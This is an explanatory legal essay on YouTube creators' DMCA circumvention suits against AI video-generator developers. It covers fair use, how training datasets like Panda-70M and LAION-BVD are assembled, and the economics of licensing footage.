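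David Millette, a YouTuber from Massachusetts, sued on different legal grounds before Ted Entertainment sued anyone. In August 2024 he filed a proposed class action against Nvidia for unjust enrichment and unfair competition over the training data for Cosmos (Cole, 2024, *Nvidia Sued for Scraping YouTube After 404 Media Investigation*). He also sued OpenAI and Google. Tubefilter (2024) described the three suits as nearly identical, though the first complaint, as it quoted it, objected to the "transcription of millions of YouTube users' videos" to train language models.

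These claims were attractive because neither requires a copyright registration, and unjust enrichment lets a person recover a benefit that someone else unfairly gained at their expense. On 24 March 2025, a California judge dismissed the state-law claims against OpenAI. Millette and another creator, Ruslana Petryazhna, dropped the Nvidia suit the same day, as Bloomberg Law's *YouTube Creators Drop AI-Training Copyright Suit Against Nvidia* (2025) reported. They did so without prejudice, which left them free to sue again. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Master List of lawsuits v. AI* (2024) recorded that the Google suit had also ended voluntarily by June 2025. The rest of the OpenAI suit moved to New York, where Judge Stein is handling a large group of copyright cases against the company.

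Federal copyright law overrides, or preempts, many state claims like these. It does so when the claim concerns the kind of work that copyright covers and the state-law right is equivalent to one that copyright gives. To avoid preemption, a claim needs an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from infringement. A claim that a company unfairly profited by copying videos usually lacks one.

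Other plaintiffs have had results similar to Millette's. In the Ziff Davis case, Stein confirmed earlier rulings that copyright law preempts unjust enrichment claims over the training of language models, as Sookman explained. Engelmayer reached the same conclusion about Reddit's unfair competition claim against SerpApi and Perplexity. Reddit argued that the claim differed from infringement because it involved circumvention, but he found that it was essentially about unauthorized copying.

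He let Reddit's claim for civil conspiracy continue. According to Loeb & Loeb, he reasoned that an agreement to circumvent was the necessary extra element. This seems a little inconsistent with his finding that circumvention was not enough to save the unfair competition claim. One explanation is that the conspiracy claim depended on the DMCA violation itself, whereas the unfair competition claim depended on what the defendants copied. YouTube creators might be able to use the same approach, but only if they could show that a company agreed with someone else to get past the measures.

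Contract claims face similar problems. In 2024, a California judge held that copyright law preempted X's attempt to use its terms of service against Bright Data, a company that scraped public posts and sold the data. YouTubers would also have to show that they can enforce YouTube's agreement with its users.

Preemption does not depend on registration, so copyright law can override a creator's state claim over an unregistered work even though the creator cannot yet sue for infringement. Section 1201 claims avoid both problems because they arise under federal law, which the Copyright Act does not preempt, and require no registration.

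### Removing copyright information

Section 1202(b) of the DMCA bans intentionally removing copyright information, which includes a work's title, author's name, and terms of use. Like section 1201, it requires no registration, and it allows larger awards. But the plaintiff must also show that the defendant knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that the removal would help or hide an infringement.

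Plaintiffs in AI cases have had mixed results with this claim. Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI intentionally removed such information survived a motion to dismiss. Raw Story, whose claim failed for lack of injury, has appealed to the Second Circuit. Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reported that a California judge dismissed a Los Angeles artist's claim that Meta removed the information from art used in training, but allowed the artist to try again. In *Doe v. GitHub*, programmers have asked the Ninth Circuit to decide whether a violation requires an identical copy of the work. If it does, a claim based on a video generator's output would rarely succeed, though one based on the downloaded file might.

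A video's channel name and description usually appear on its YouTube page, not in the file. A company that downloads only the file could argue that it removed nothing, because its copy may never have included them. Creators who put a watermark or spoken credit in their videos would have a better claim if the company cropped or cut it out.

Because section 1202 requires a link to infringement, fair use can also defeat a claim under it. After Judge Vince Chhabria found in *Kadrey v. Meta* that Meta had made fair use of several authors' books, he rejected their section 1202 claim too. He reasoned that if the use was not an infringement, removing the copyright information could not have helped or hidden one. The creators suing over YouTube hope that a fair use finding would not defeat their claims under section 1201(a).

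### Trafficking in tools

Ted Entertainment accuses AI companies of using tools to get past YouTube's measures, not of supplying those tools. Reddit brought both types of claim. It sued SerpApi for trafficking in tools that defeat access controls, under section 1201(a)(2), and copy controls, under section 1201(b). Engelmayer allowed the access-control claim but dismissed the copy-control claim.

He reasoned that Google's SearchGuard blocks automated programs but does not limit what people do with search results once they have them, so it is an access control and not a measure that protects a copyright owner's rights. He wrote that treating it as both would be "contrary to the DMCA's text and structure."

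The ruling helps the YouTube creators by supporting the view that a system can control access even when it is mainly meant to stop bulk collection. But it also suggests that judges should keep access controls and copy controls apart, as Apple argues. Engelmayer's decision need not conflict with the Ninth Circuit's view in *VidAngel* that one measure can do both jobs, since on his account SearchGuard only controls access. YouTube's rolling cipher allegedly controls both access and copying.

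If a court decided that the cipher only controls copying, creators would lose their claim against companies that only ran yt-dlp. They might still have a claim against a company that wrote its own downloader, because section 1201(b) bans *manufacturing* a tool designed mainly to defeat copy controls, as well as offering it to others. The company could respond that the provision ends with the words "or otherwise traffic," which suggest that Congress was concerned with tools that people distribute. The creators suing Apple have little reason to test this argument while their section 1201(a) claim survives, and they allege that Apple used an existing program or something similar.

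### Circumvention without infringement

Creators have less to prove under the ban on circumventing access controls than under these alternatives. In the Ninth Circuit, *MDY v. Blizzard* established that they do not need to prove infringement. The court found that players who used MDY's program broke their contract with Blizzard but did not infringe its copyright. It still held that MDY had violated section 1201(a)(2) by selling a tool that got past Blizzard's access control.

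The court relied mainly on a difference in wording. Section 1201(b) refers to measures that protect "a right of a copyright owner," while section 1201(a) refers only to access to a work. If Congress had wanted every circumvention claim to involve infringement, it could have used the same language in both.

The Federal Circuit had taken the opposite view in *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004). Chamberlain made garage door openers that used a changing "rolling code." Skylink sold a universal remote that could open the doors without generating the code in the usual way. Chamberlain argued that the remote circumvented a control on access to the software inside its openers. The court rejected the claim, holding that circumvention is unlawful only if the access it allows is reasonably related to the rights that copyright protects. Customers had bought the software and were entitled to run it, so using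 another remote did not infringe copyright.

The judges worried that otherwise a manufacturer could put a simple lock on any product containing some copyrighted software, then use the DMCA to keep out competing accessories. It could also stop customers from using the software in ways that copyright law allows. In the court's view, Congress had created a new way to enforce copyright, but not a new property right.

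That concern is persuasive for garage doors, where copyright has little to do with the dispute, but it is harder to reconcile with the rest of section 1201. The Librarian of Congress's exemptions for lawful uses would be largely unnecessary if people could violate the ban only by infringing or helping someone else infringe. *MDY* seems closer to the text, though *Chamberlain* protects better against opportunistic claims.

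Even if *Chamberlain* applied in California, the YouTube creators might satisfy it. Saving a complete copy of a video involves the owner's right to reproduce it, which exists without registration. A company would have to show that it had a right to make the copies, and fair use would be the obvious argument. It could not rely on Skylink's argument that its customers were using something they had bought. Adopting *Chamberlain* would therefore bring fair use into the case, but might not end the case.

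### Whether fair use is a defense to circumvention

Fair use allows some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the market. Under the statute, a fair use "is not an infringement of copyright," so the defense is a poor fit for a circumvention claim, which alleges a separate violation. Ted Entertainment told Judge Freeman that OpenAI cannot rely on fair use "as though Plaintiffs had pleaded infringement."

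The Ninth Circuit, however, has not decided whether fair use can be a defense to a violation of section 1201. It left the question open in a footnote in *MDY* because MDY had not claimed that its customers were making fair use of the game. A company can therefore accept *MDY*'s holding that circumvention does not require infringement and still argue for a fair use defense.

Companies can also cite section 1201(c)(1), which provides that section 1201 does not affect "defenses to copyright infringement, including fair use." Read literally, this preserves the defense in infringement suits and does not address circumvention suits. The Second Circuit read it that way in *Corley*, a DVD decryption case, and added that fair use does not guarantee people the right to copy a work by whatever technique they prefer. Someone who wants to criticize a film can still quote its dialogue or describe its scenes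 without decrypting the disc.

Nvidia has made fair use part of its argument about the statute. Law360's *Ted Entertainment, Inc. et al v. Nvidia Corporation* reported Nvidia's position that Congress did not ban people from circumventing copy controls because it wanted the public to be able to make fair use of works. Nvidia argues that courts will take away that freedom if they treat copy controls as access controls. This argument uses fair use as a reason to classify YouTube's measures as copy controls, so it does not depend on a fair use defense.

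Nvidia has a reasonable point about Congress's purpose. Under the creators' reading, a website could make even a fair use unlawful by building copying restrictions into the delivery of each page or video. A teacher who saved a thirty-second clip to discuss in class might defeat an infringement claim but still be liable for circumvention. An AI company could likewise prove that training is fair use and still owe damages for every download.

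The creators respond that Congress considered this problem and, "[r]ather than make fair use a general license to circumvent," as Ted Entertainment put it, wrote specific exemptions and set up the rulemaking every three years. The D.C. Circuit has described the ban as one on "digital trespass," and in *Green v. Department of Justice* (2024) it rejected a broad First Amendment challenge to the ban. The comparison with trespass explains why a good purpose may not be enough. A scholar's right to quote a diary doesn't include a right to break into a house to read it. The comparison is less convincing for a public YouTube video, because the owner has already invited everyone to watch.

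The rulemaking does account for fair use, but only in advance and only for uses the Librarian approves. One existing exemption lets researchers at nonprofit universities get around the protection on films to analyze them in bulk by computer. It restricts how they acquire and secure the copies, and it does not cover a company training a commercial model. An AI developer could ask for a broader exemption in the next round. It would have to show that the ban hinders a use that is probably lawful, so the outcome would depend partly on how courts rule on fair use and AI training.

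### Where the fair use rulings stand

In June 2025, two California judges each found that training language models was fair use on the facts before them. In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use because its purpose was so different from that of the books. Anthropic had pirated many of the books, however, and he held that keeping them in a permanent library was a separate use that was not fair. Anthropic then settled, so the Ninth Circuit will not review his decision.

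In *Kadrey*, Chhabria ruled for Meta but made clear that he would often expect copyright owners to win. A model can produce enough new material to flood the market for the works it trained on, and he thought this harm could outweigh a transformative purpose. The plaintiffs had presented too little evidence of this harm. Contreras (2026) summarized the holding in *AI Copyright* as "usually not fair use," with Meta winning because of the plaintiffs' poor lawyering.

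The thirteen plaintiffs in *Kadrey* later asked to appeal early, citing the conflicting rulings, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. Contreras's summary from 30 July 2026 lists a trial scheduled on other issues but no early appeal of the fair use ruling. The Ninth Circuit might not consider fair use in that case until after the trial.

The Third Circuit could be the first appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training. In June 2026 it heard arguments in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, where a Delaware court had found that ROSS's use of the publisher's legal summaries was not fair use. ROSS used them to build a competing search tool for lawyers. The tool did not generate text, so a ruling against ROSS could leave generative AI companies some room to argue that their cases are different.

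More trial court decisions are likely. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* predicted that the New York cases against OpenAI would reach summary judgment on fair use in August 2026, and that cases against Google, Stability AI and Nvidia would see major motions the same year. Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026* (2026) described judges as moving toward agreement that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, but disagreeing sharply about other issues.

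No US court appears to have decided whether training a video generator is fair use. Chhabria's concern about the market could matter in such a case, because a generator that makes cheap videos might compete for the same viewers and advertising as the creators whose clips it learned from. The effect probably varies by subject. Viewers may accept an AI-generated clip of scenery in place of a filmed one, but people who watch the H3 podcast for its hosts are less likely to switch.

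The creators' current claim may also affect a later fair use argument. Alsup treated acquiring pirated books separately from training, while Chhabria thought downloading had to be judged in light of its ultimate purpose. If a court finds that a company violated section 1201 to get its videos, a copyright owner with registered works could use that finding in an infringement suit. The finding might count heavily against the company under Alsup's approach, at least for any files it kept after training, but under Chhabria's it would probably matter less than whether the generator harmed the market for the videos.

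## How companies obtain video to train generators, and what the rulings change

A company that wins a fair use case over training could still be liable under section 1201 for how it fetched the videos. Companies therefore have to consider how they got each video. For years, many AI researchers have started from free lists of YouTube links.

### What a generator learns from

Most video generators learn from short clips paired with written descriptions. During training, software adds random noise to a clip, and the model learns to remove it using the description as a guide. After enough examples, the model can produce a new clip from pure noise and a user's prompt.

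Cutting video into good clips is difficult. *Panda-70M* (Chen, Chao and colleagues, 2024) explains that a clip should stick to one subject, so that a single caption describes it accurately, but should also be long enough to contain meaningful motion. If a clip jumps from a kitchen to a beach, a caption about the kitchen is wrong for half of it. A half-second shot of a golfer standing still teaches a model nothing about a swing.

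The same researchers, most of them at Snap, tested whether training on their clips improved a video generator. They used about 2.5 million of the clips to train only the motion part of AnimateDiff, which adds motion to an existing image generator. On a measure of how much generated videos differ from real ones, where lower is better, their version scored 421.9 and the official version 499.3. The official version was trained on a similar number of videos, so the improvement probably came from better clips and captions. The test used short, low-resolution videos, and the two versions were almost equal at matching a written prompt.

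Developers also need many clips. Several older generators in that comparison, including ByteDance's MagicVideo, one of the models in the creators' suit, were each trained on 10 million videos. In January 2025, Nvidia reported that it had collected about 20 million hours of video for Cosmos and cut roughly 100 million clips from that footage for the main stage of training.

### How researchers build a link list

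HD-VILA-100M, the Microsoft dataset behind Panda-70M, is also a list of links with no footage. In *Advancing High-Resolution Video-Language Representation with Large-Scale Video Transcriptions*, Xue, Hang and colleagues (2021) describe how they built it to help models connect video with language, for tasks such as video search.

The researchers began with YouTube's official topics, looked for popular channels such as BBC Earth, and added videos from two earlier datasets, which gave them a list of 14 million videos. They kept only those with English subtitles and a resolution of 720p, and limited each category to 30,000 hours so that no subject dominated. This left about 3.3 million videos in 15 categories. They then matched each subtitle sentence to the part of the video where someone speaks it, which produced 103 million clips.

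Subtitles are poor captions for training a generator, because people on camera often talk about things that viewers cannot see. Snap's team therefore cut the videos again, this time using software that split each one wherever the shot changed, then rejoined neighboring pieces that looked alike. In a test on 1,000 videos, the resulting clips averaged 7.9 seconds, compared with 4.1 seconds from splitting alone.

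The team then used several AI models, eight in all, to write candidate captions for every clip, because no single model it tried could write a good caption for more than 31% of videos, while at least one succeeded for 84.7%. People chose the best caption for 100,000 videos, and the team used those choices to train another model to choose captions for the rest.

Requiring subtitles affected whose work ended up in the dataset. Chen and colleagues list its main categories as news, television shows, documentaries, first-person footage, and instructional and narrative videos. They name the shortage of videos without speech as a limitation. Such a process would select videos such as a podcast or a series of golf lessons.

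The table shows how these datasets have grown. Its figures come from a comparison in *LAION-BVD* (Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues, 2026), the paper that describes the newest and largest one.

| Dataset | Released | Source videos | Clips | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HowTo100M | 2019 | 1.2 million | 136 million | 134,500 |
| HD-VILA-100M | 2021 | 3.3 million | 103 million | 371,500 |
| InternVid | 2023 | 7.1 million | 234 million | 760,300 |
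| Panda-70M | 2024 | 3.8 million | 70.7 million | 167,000 |
| LAION-BVD | 2026 | 80 million | 1.8 billion (estimate) | 13.5 million |

The count for Panda-70M is puzzling because the dataset supposedly draws all its videos from HD-VILA-100M, which has fewer. Ted Entertainment's count is about 3.1 million. If courts award damages per video, the larger count would raise the range of possible damages for a class covering the whole dataset by almost a quarter, to between $760 million and $9.5 billion.

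Researchers also build new lists from old ones. At least four other datasets in the comparison, including Panda-70M and Koala-36M, took their videos from HD-VILA-100M, and another, OpenVid-1M, drew partly on Panda-70M. A video that Microsoft's researchers selected in 2021 may therefore appear in several later datasets.

### What a user of the list has to do

Users of *hdvila 100M*, a copy of the Microsoft dataset on the AI data-sharing site Hugging Face, receive a table in which each row lists a clip's name, the video's YouTube ID and address, start and end times, and a caption. One row covers the first five seconds of a video and describes "a man standing in front of a yellow house."

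This copy of the dataset lists page addresses. Panda-70M derives from the dataset, so it very likely does too, which weakens Apple's argument that a company with the list didn't need a descrambling tool.

To use a list, a developer has to download the videos, cut them at the listed times and match each clip with its caption. Some videos will be gone because creators have deleted them or made them private. *Action100M* (Chen, Kasarla and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that Meta built from the 1.2 million videos in HowTo100M to teach models to recognize actions. The researchers could retrieve transcripts for only 72% of the videos and note that many had become unavailable since 2019. A company that downloaded the videos on a list early may therefore have some that a later user cannot get.

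The LAION-BVD project gives the most detailed recent account of downloading at scale. LAION, a German nonprofit, worked with university researchers and the company Wynd Labs to extract 4.7 billion possible video links from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They kept 1.3 billion that led to YouTube, Vimeo or Dailymotion. They tried to download 130 million of the videos and got about 80 million, 97.1% of them from YouTube.

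Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the downloader yt-dlp on 2,000 virtual servers. To "ensure robust access to video content," they sent their requests through a residential proxy network, which makes traffic appear to come from ordinary household connections. This is close to the method the creators accuse Apple of using. The creators' inference is more plausible because a well-equipped team that needed millions of YouTube videos chose the same downloader and also spread its requests over many addresses, though this doesn't show what Apple did.

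The project also helps Apple on one point, because the researchers downloaded whole videos and cut them into clips afterward. This supports counting damages per video rather than per clip.

### Where the legal risk falls

Publishing a link does not circumvent anything, but whoever compiles a list of links may still be liable for their own downloads, since they have to watch or process the videos to cut and caption them. The creators say Snap is liable in this way.

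Labeling a dataset "research only" gives its users little protection. Snap can license only what it owns in *Panda-70M* (2024), such as the captions and the choice of cuts. A graduate student who downloads the videos for a thesis could violate the ban in the same way as a company that downloads them for a product, though a creator would have less reason to sue the student.

Copyright exceptions in other countries do not authorize circumvention in the United States. GitHub's *WebVid Dataset* describes a collection of 10 million videos and captions scraped from stock footage sites, and relies on British exceptions for non-commercial research and private study. Those exceptions allow some copying in Britain, but they would not allow someone in California to circumvent a measure protecting the same video.

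LAION also goes beyond the usual link list by letting research institutions that accept its terms download the video files from it, while publishing the addresses and captions. A university that takes copies from LAION would not have to download anything from YouTube, so a circumvention claim would fit those who made the original downloads better than the university. The university would still be copying the videos, and an owner with a registered work could sue it for infringement. Whether US law applies to the original downloads could depend on where the servers and the people running them were.

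A company that buys finished copies faces less risk under section 1201, but its lawyers would still want to know how the seller obtained each file. A contract that promises "licensed data" offers limited protection if the seller ripped the videos and cannot pay when the owners sue.

### What developers disclose

Researchers usually name the datasets they use, because other researchers need to compare results. Apple's paper named Panda-70M, and Meta's Action100M paper named HowTo100M. Companies say much less about the training data for products they sell. OpenAI's September 2025 safety report for Sora 2 listed only public information from the internet and material from partners, users and the company's own trainers, so a creator cannot search it for a channel name.

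Naming a dataset made Apple easier to sue, so a careful lawyer might now advise a company to leave such details out of its papers. That would make research harder to reproduce without making the training any more lawful.

Two disclosure laws limit companies' ability to do this. One, a California law in effect since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must list the sources or owners of the datasets and indicate whether the datasets include copyrighted material and whether the developer bought or licensed them. But it only has to be high-level, so a developer might be able to comply without identifying any individual video.

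The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can include video generators, to publish a summary of their training data in a standard form. The form calls for the names of the large public datasets they used and the web domains they scraped most heavily. A creator who learns that a company used Panda-70M can look for their own videos in that dataset, but an entry for YouTube's domain would show only that the company scraped the site. If a company scraped YouTube without using a public list of videos, neither law would give creators a way to find out which videos it took.

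### What a license costs

Companies can avoid circumventing YouTube's technical protections by getting files from people who have the right to supply them. A creator usually keeps the original recording and can send it directly to the buyer, often in better quality than YouTube streams.

The published prices are low. Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that AI companies were paying creators $1 to $4 per minute for unused footage, with the higher rates for material such as drone and 4K video. Those prices are almost two years old, and creators may want more for finished videos than for leftovers, but the figures still give a rough idea of what a company saves by scraping.

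At those rates, the 167,000 hours of clips in Panda-70M would cost between $10 million and $40 million, or about $3 to $13 per source video, since the dataset uses around three minutes of each. If courts count one act of circumvention per video, even the $200 minimum would be many times the license fee. Licensing all 13.5 million hours of LAION-BVD would cost between about $800 million and $3.2 billion, which only the largest companies could consider.

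The real cost would be higher because a buyer must find the owners, negotiate with them and check what they own. A vlog may contain background music, a clip from a film or the faces of people who never agreed to appear in a training set. A buyer pays for this work, which scrapers skip, even on videos it rejects.

Stock libraries make licensing easier because they have already collected many of the necessary permissions. Reuters reported in April 2024 that Apple, Amazon, Google and Meta had all made deals with Shutterstock, initially worth $25 million to $50 million each, for material that included images, video and music. Apple thus had at least one lawful source of training material. But much stock footage consists of short, polished shots without natural sound, and a model trained mostly on such shots may be poor at generating shaky phone video or long conversations.

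Some companies sell video generators that they say they trained on authorized material. Adobe says it trained its Firefly video model on public-domain content and licensed content such as Adobe Stock. Moonvalley, a start-up that works with filmmakers, says it used only licensed footage to train a model it released in 2025. Outsiders cannot easily check these claims. If they are accurate, a company can build a usable generator without scraping YouTube, though these products do not show that it could match the best models that way.

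Film studios hold some of the best footage, but less of it than people might expect. In September 2024, Lionsgate agreed to let Runway train a custom model on its library of more than 20,000 titles. At two hours each, they would total about 40,000 hours, roughly a quarter of the Panda-70M dataset. A year later, TheWrap reported that the project had run into trouble, partly because the library was too small to support a model by itself. The rights of actors and others who worked on the films were also a problem, because a studio that owns a film does not necessarily hold every right that an AI model might affect.

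A studio's library may be more useful for adapting a general model to a particular style. But the developer then needs other video to train the general model, which again raises the question of where that video came from.

### YouTube's training setting and Google's own use

In December 2024, YouTube added a setting, off by default, that lets creators allow outside companies to train on their videos. Creators could approve every outside company or choose from a list that included Apple, Amazon, ByteDance, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Runway. Creators have since sued all seven.

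The setting recorded a creator's permission but did not provide payment or a way to download the videos. YouTube said its ban on unauthorized scraping still applied, so a company with a creator's approval would still have to get the files from YouTube or the creator.

A company that used yt-dlp to download videos whose owners had agreed to the training would have a better defense than Apple has. The owners could still argue that they had approved the use of their videos but not the way the company took them. No court appears to have decided that question, and a company could avoid it by including permission to download in its agreement with the creator.

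The setting probably won't help Apple with the downloads at issue, because Apple's paper is dated 10 December 2024, shortly before YouTube announced the setting. The setting may matter more for newer models. Creators who turned it on would be in a different position from the rest of a proposed class, and a court might have to exclude them. Most others left it off, but that proves little, since people often leave a default alone without making a decision.

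Google confirmed to CNBC in June 2025 that it trains models, including its video generator Veo 3, on YouTube videos. It said it used only part of the collection and honored its agreements with creators and media companies. Under YouTube's terms, uploaders give the company a broad license to use their videos in connection with its service and business. The YouTube setting that covers training by outside companies does not limit Google's own training.

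YouTube said in 2025 that people had uploaded about 20 billion videos. One percent of that is 200 million videos, two and a half times as many as LAION and its partners downloaded.

Creators who dislike YouTube's terms can leave, but few can afford to give up its audience.

The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Google's use of YouTube videos for AI training in December 2025. It noted that creators could not upload to YouTube without letting Google use their data, that Google did not pay them for it, and that YouTube's policies barred rival developers from training on the same videos. The US rulings on circumvention could strengthen the ban on rivals, because a developer that ignores it may face federal damages as well as a contract claim.

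Several of the companies the creators are suing have large video collections of their own. ByteDance has TikTok, Meta has Facebook and Instagram, Snap has Snapchat, and Amazon owns the streaming site Twitch. Their terms of service and privacy law determine what they can do with those videos, but section 1201 is unlikely to stop a platform from reading files on its own servers. Runway and most other start-ups have no comparable collections.

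### Commissioned, open and synthetic video

A company can also pay people to film what it needs. In 2024, Bloomberg reported that Adobe was offering contributors $120 for sets of videos showing people walking, expressing emotions or doing other everyday things. The pay averaged $2.62 per minute and could reach about $7.25. Commissioned footage comes with clear permissions, and the buyer can request the movements its model gets wrong.

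Commissioned video is slow to produce in large amounts, however. Assembly101, a research dataset of people putting together and taking apart toys, contains 513 hours of footage, while Panda-70M has more than 300 times as much. So commissioned video is more practical for filling gaps than for the first stage of training.

Public-domain video carries the least legal risk, because section 1201(a) covers only copyrighted works. Material that US federal employees make as part of their jobs, such as much of NASA's footage, generally has no US copyright, and films released in 1930 entered the US public domain in January 2026. But a generator trained only on space footage and early sound films would have few examples from which to produce modern streets, phones or clothes.

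Creative Commons video covers more of modern life. A company that downloads an openly licensed video from a site with a download button has nothing to circumvent, but if it rips the same video from YouTube, it again has to argue about whether the license covers getting past the cipher. Either way, it must trust that the uploader had the right to grant the license, and follow any conditions about credit or commercial use.

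The remaining option is to generate the training video with software for games and visual effects, which can render a scene from any angle and record exactly how each object moves. Nvidia reported that synthetic rendering made up about 4% of the clips for Cosmos. Rendered scenes are good for teaching a model camera movement and simple physics, but they lack much of the variety of real life.

Companies can also train a new model on clips generated by an older one. This avoids a new download, but the new model may learn the older one's mistakes, such as hands that pass through objects. A company that scraped YouTube to train the older model remains liable for those downloads, though someone who only uses the clips to train a new model probably has not circumvented anything.

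### Who gains and who loses

Most of the documented moves toward licensed video came before the rulings by Seeborg and the other judges, so the rulings did not create that market. Shutterstock's deals, YouTube's setting, Lionsgate's agreement and the payments to creators all date from January 2025 or earlier, when no court had ruled on a circumvention claim against a maker of video generators. Companies had other reasons to pay, including the infringement suits, the quality of the footage and customers who wanted legal assurances.

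The rulings have not ended large-scale downloading either. Hochlehnert and colleagues published an account of downloading 80 million videos in August 2026, seven months after *Cordova* and in the same month as the Snap decision. Their dataset is for research, and its newest videos date from early 2024, so it is weak evidence of what commercial developers are doing now.

If courts ultimately accept the creators' theory, Google will probably benefit most, because it owns YouTube and could train on its videos while rivals would risk damages for taking them. YouTube could also sell companies approved downloads and share the money with creators who agree. Creators might welcome a simple way to get paid, but they would probably have little power to negotiate their share, since only YouTube could offer this arrangement.

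Large AI companies would lose a cheap source of video but could afford to replace it. Tens of millions of dollars for a dataset the size of Panda-70M is little compared with what they spend on computers. Some also have models trained before the rulings. Unless a court orders a company to delete such a model, the company keeps the benefit of the earlier scraping even if it pays damages.

Start-ups would probably suffer most. A new company without a video platform might have to spend much of its first investment on footage or build on someone else's model. It could instead specialize in a field where a few thousand hours are enough, such as product advertisements or medical animation. If a start-up has already scraped video, investors and buyers may worry about a legal claim worth more than the company.

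Academic researchers have little money for licenses and depend on free datasets to check what companies report. LAION argues that large video datasets, and the models trained on them, are increasingly concentrated in a few mostly American companies, which limits independent research. The concern is reasonable, although LAION has a stake in the issue. If researchers stop sharing link lists because people who use them could be sued, the public will know less about how video models learn, while companies with private collections will continue training.

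The existing exemption for universities that analyze films in bulk does not cover public YouTube streams. It applies only to discs and digital downloads that the university owns or licenses without a time limit. Researchers could ask for a wider exemption in the next rulemaking and point to link-list datasets as concrete examples of work that the ban hinders.

Creators would gain some bargaining power, but perhaps not much income. If each of Matt Fisher's eight listed videos ran for ten minutes, licensing them all would bring in $80 to $320 at the reported rates. A channel with thousands of hours of footage could earn a useful sum, and one with unusual material might negotiate a better price. For most YouTubers, being able to refuse may matter more than the fee, especially if they expect the generator to compete with them.

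That ability depends on YouTube continuing to protect the videos, and on creators finding out when someone takes them. Creators who want to keep their work out of training altogether would also have to deal with Google, which the rulings do not affect.
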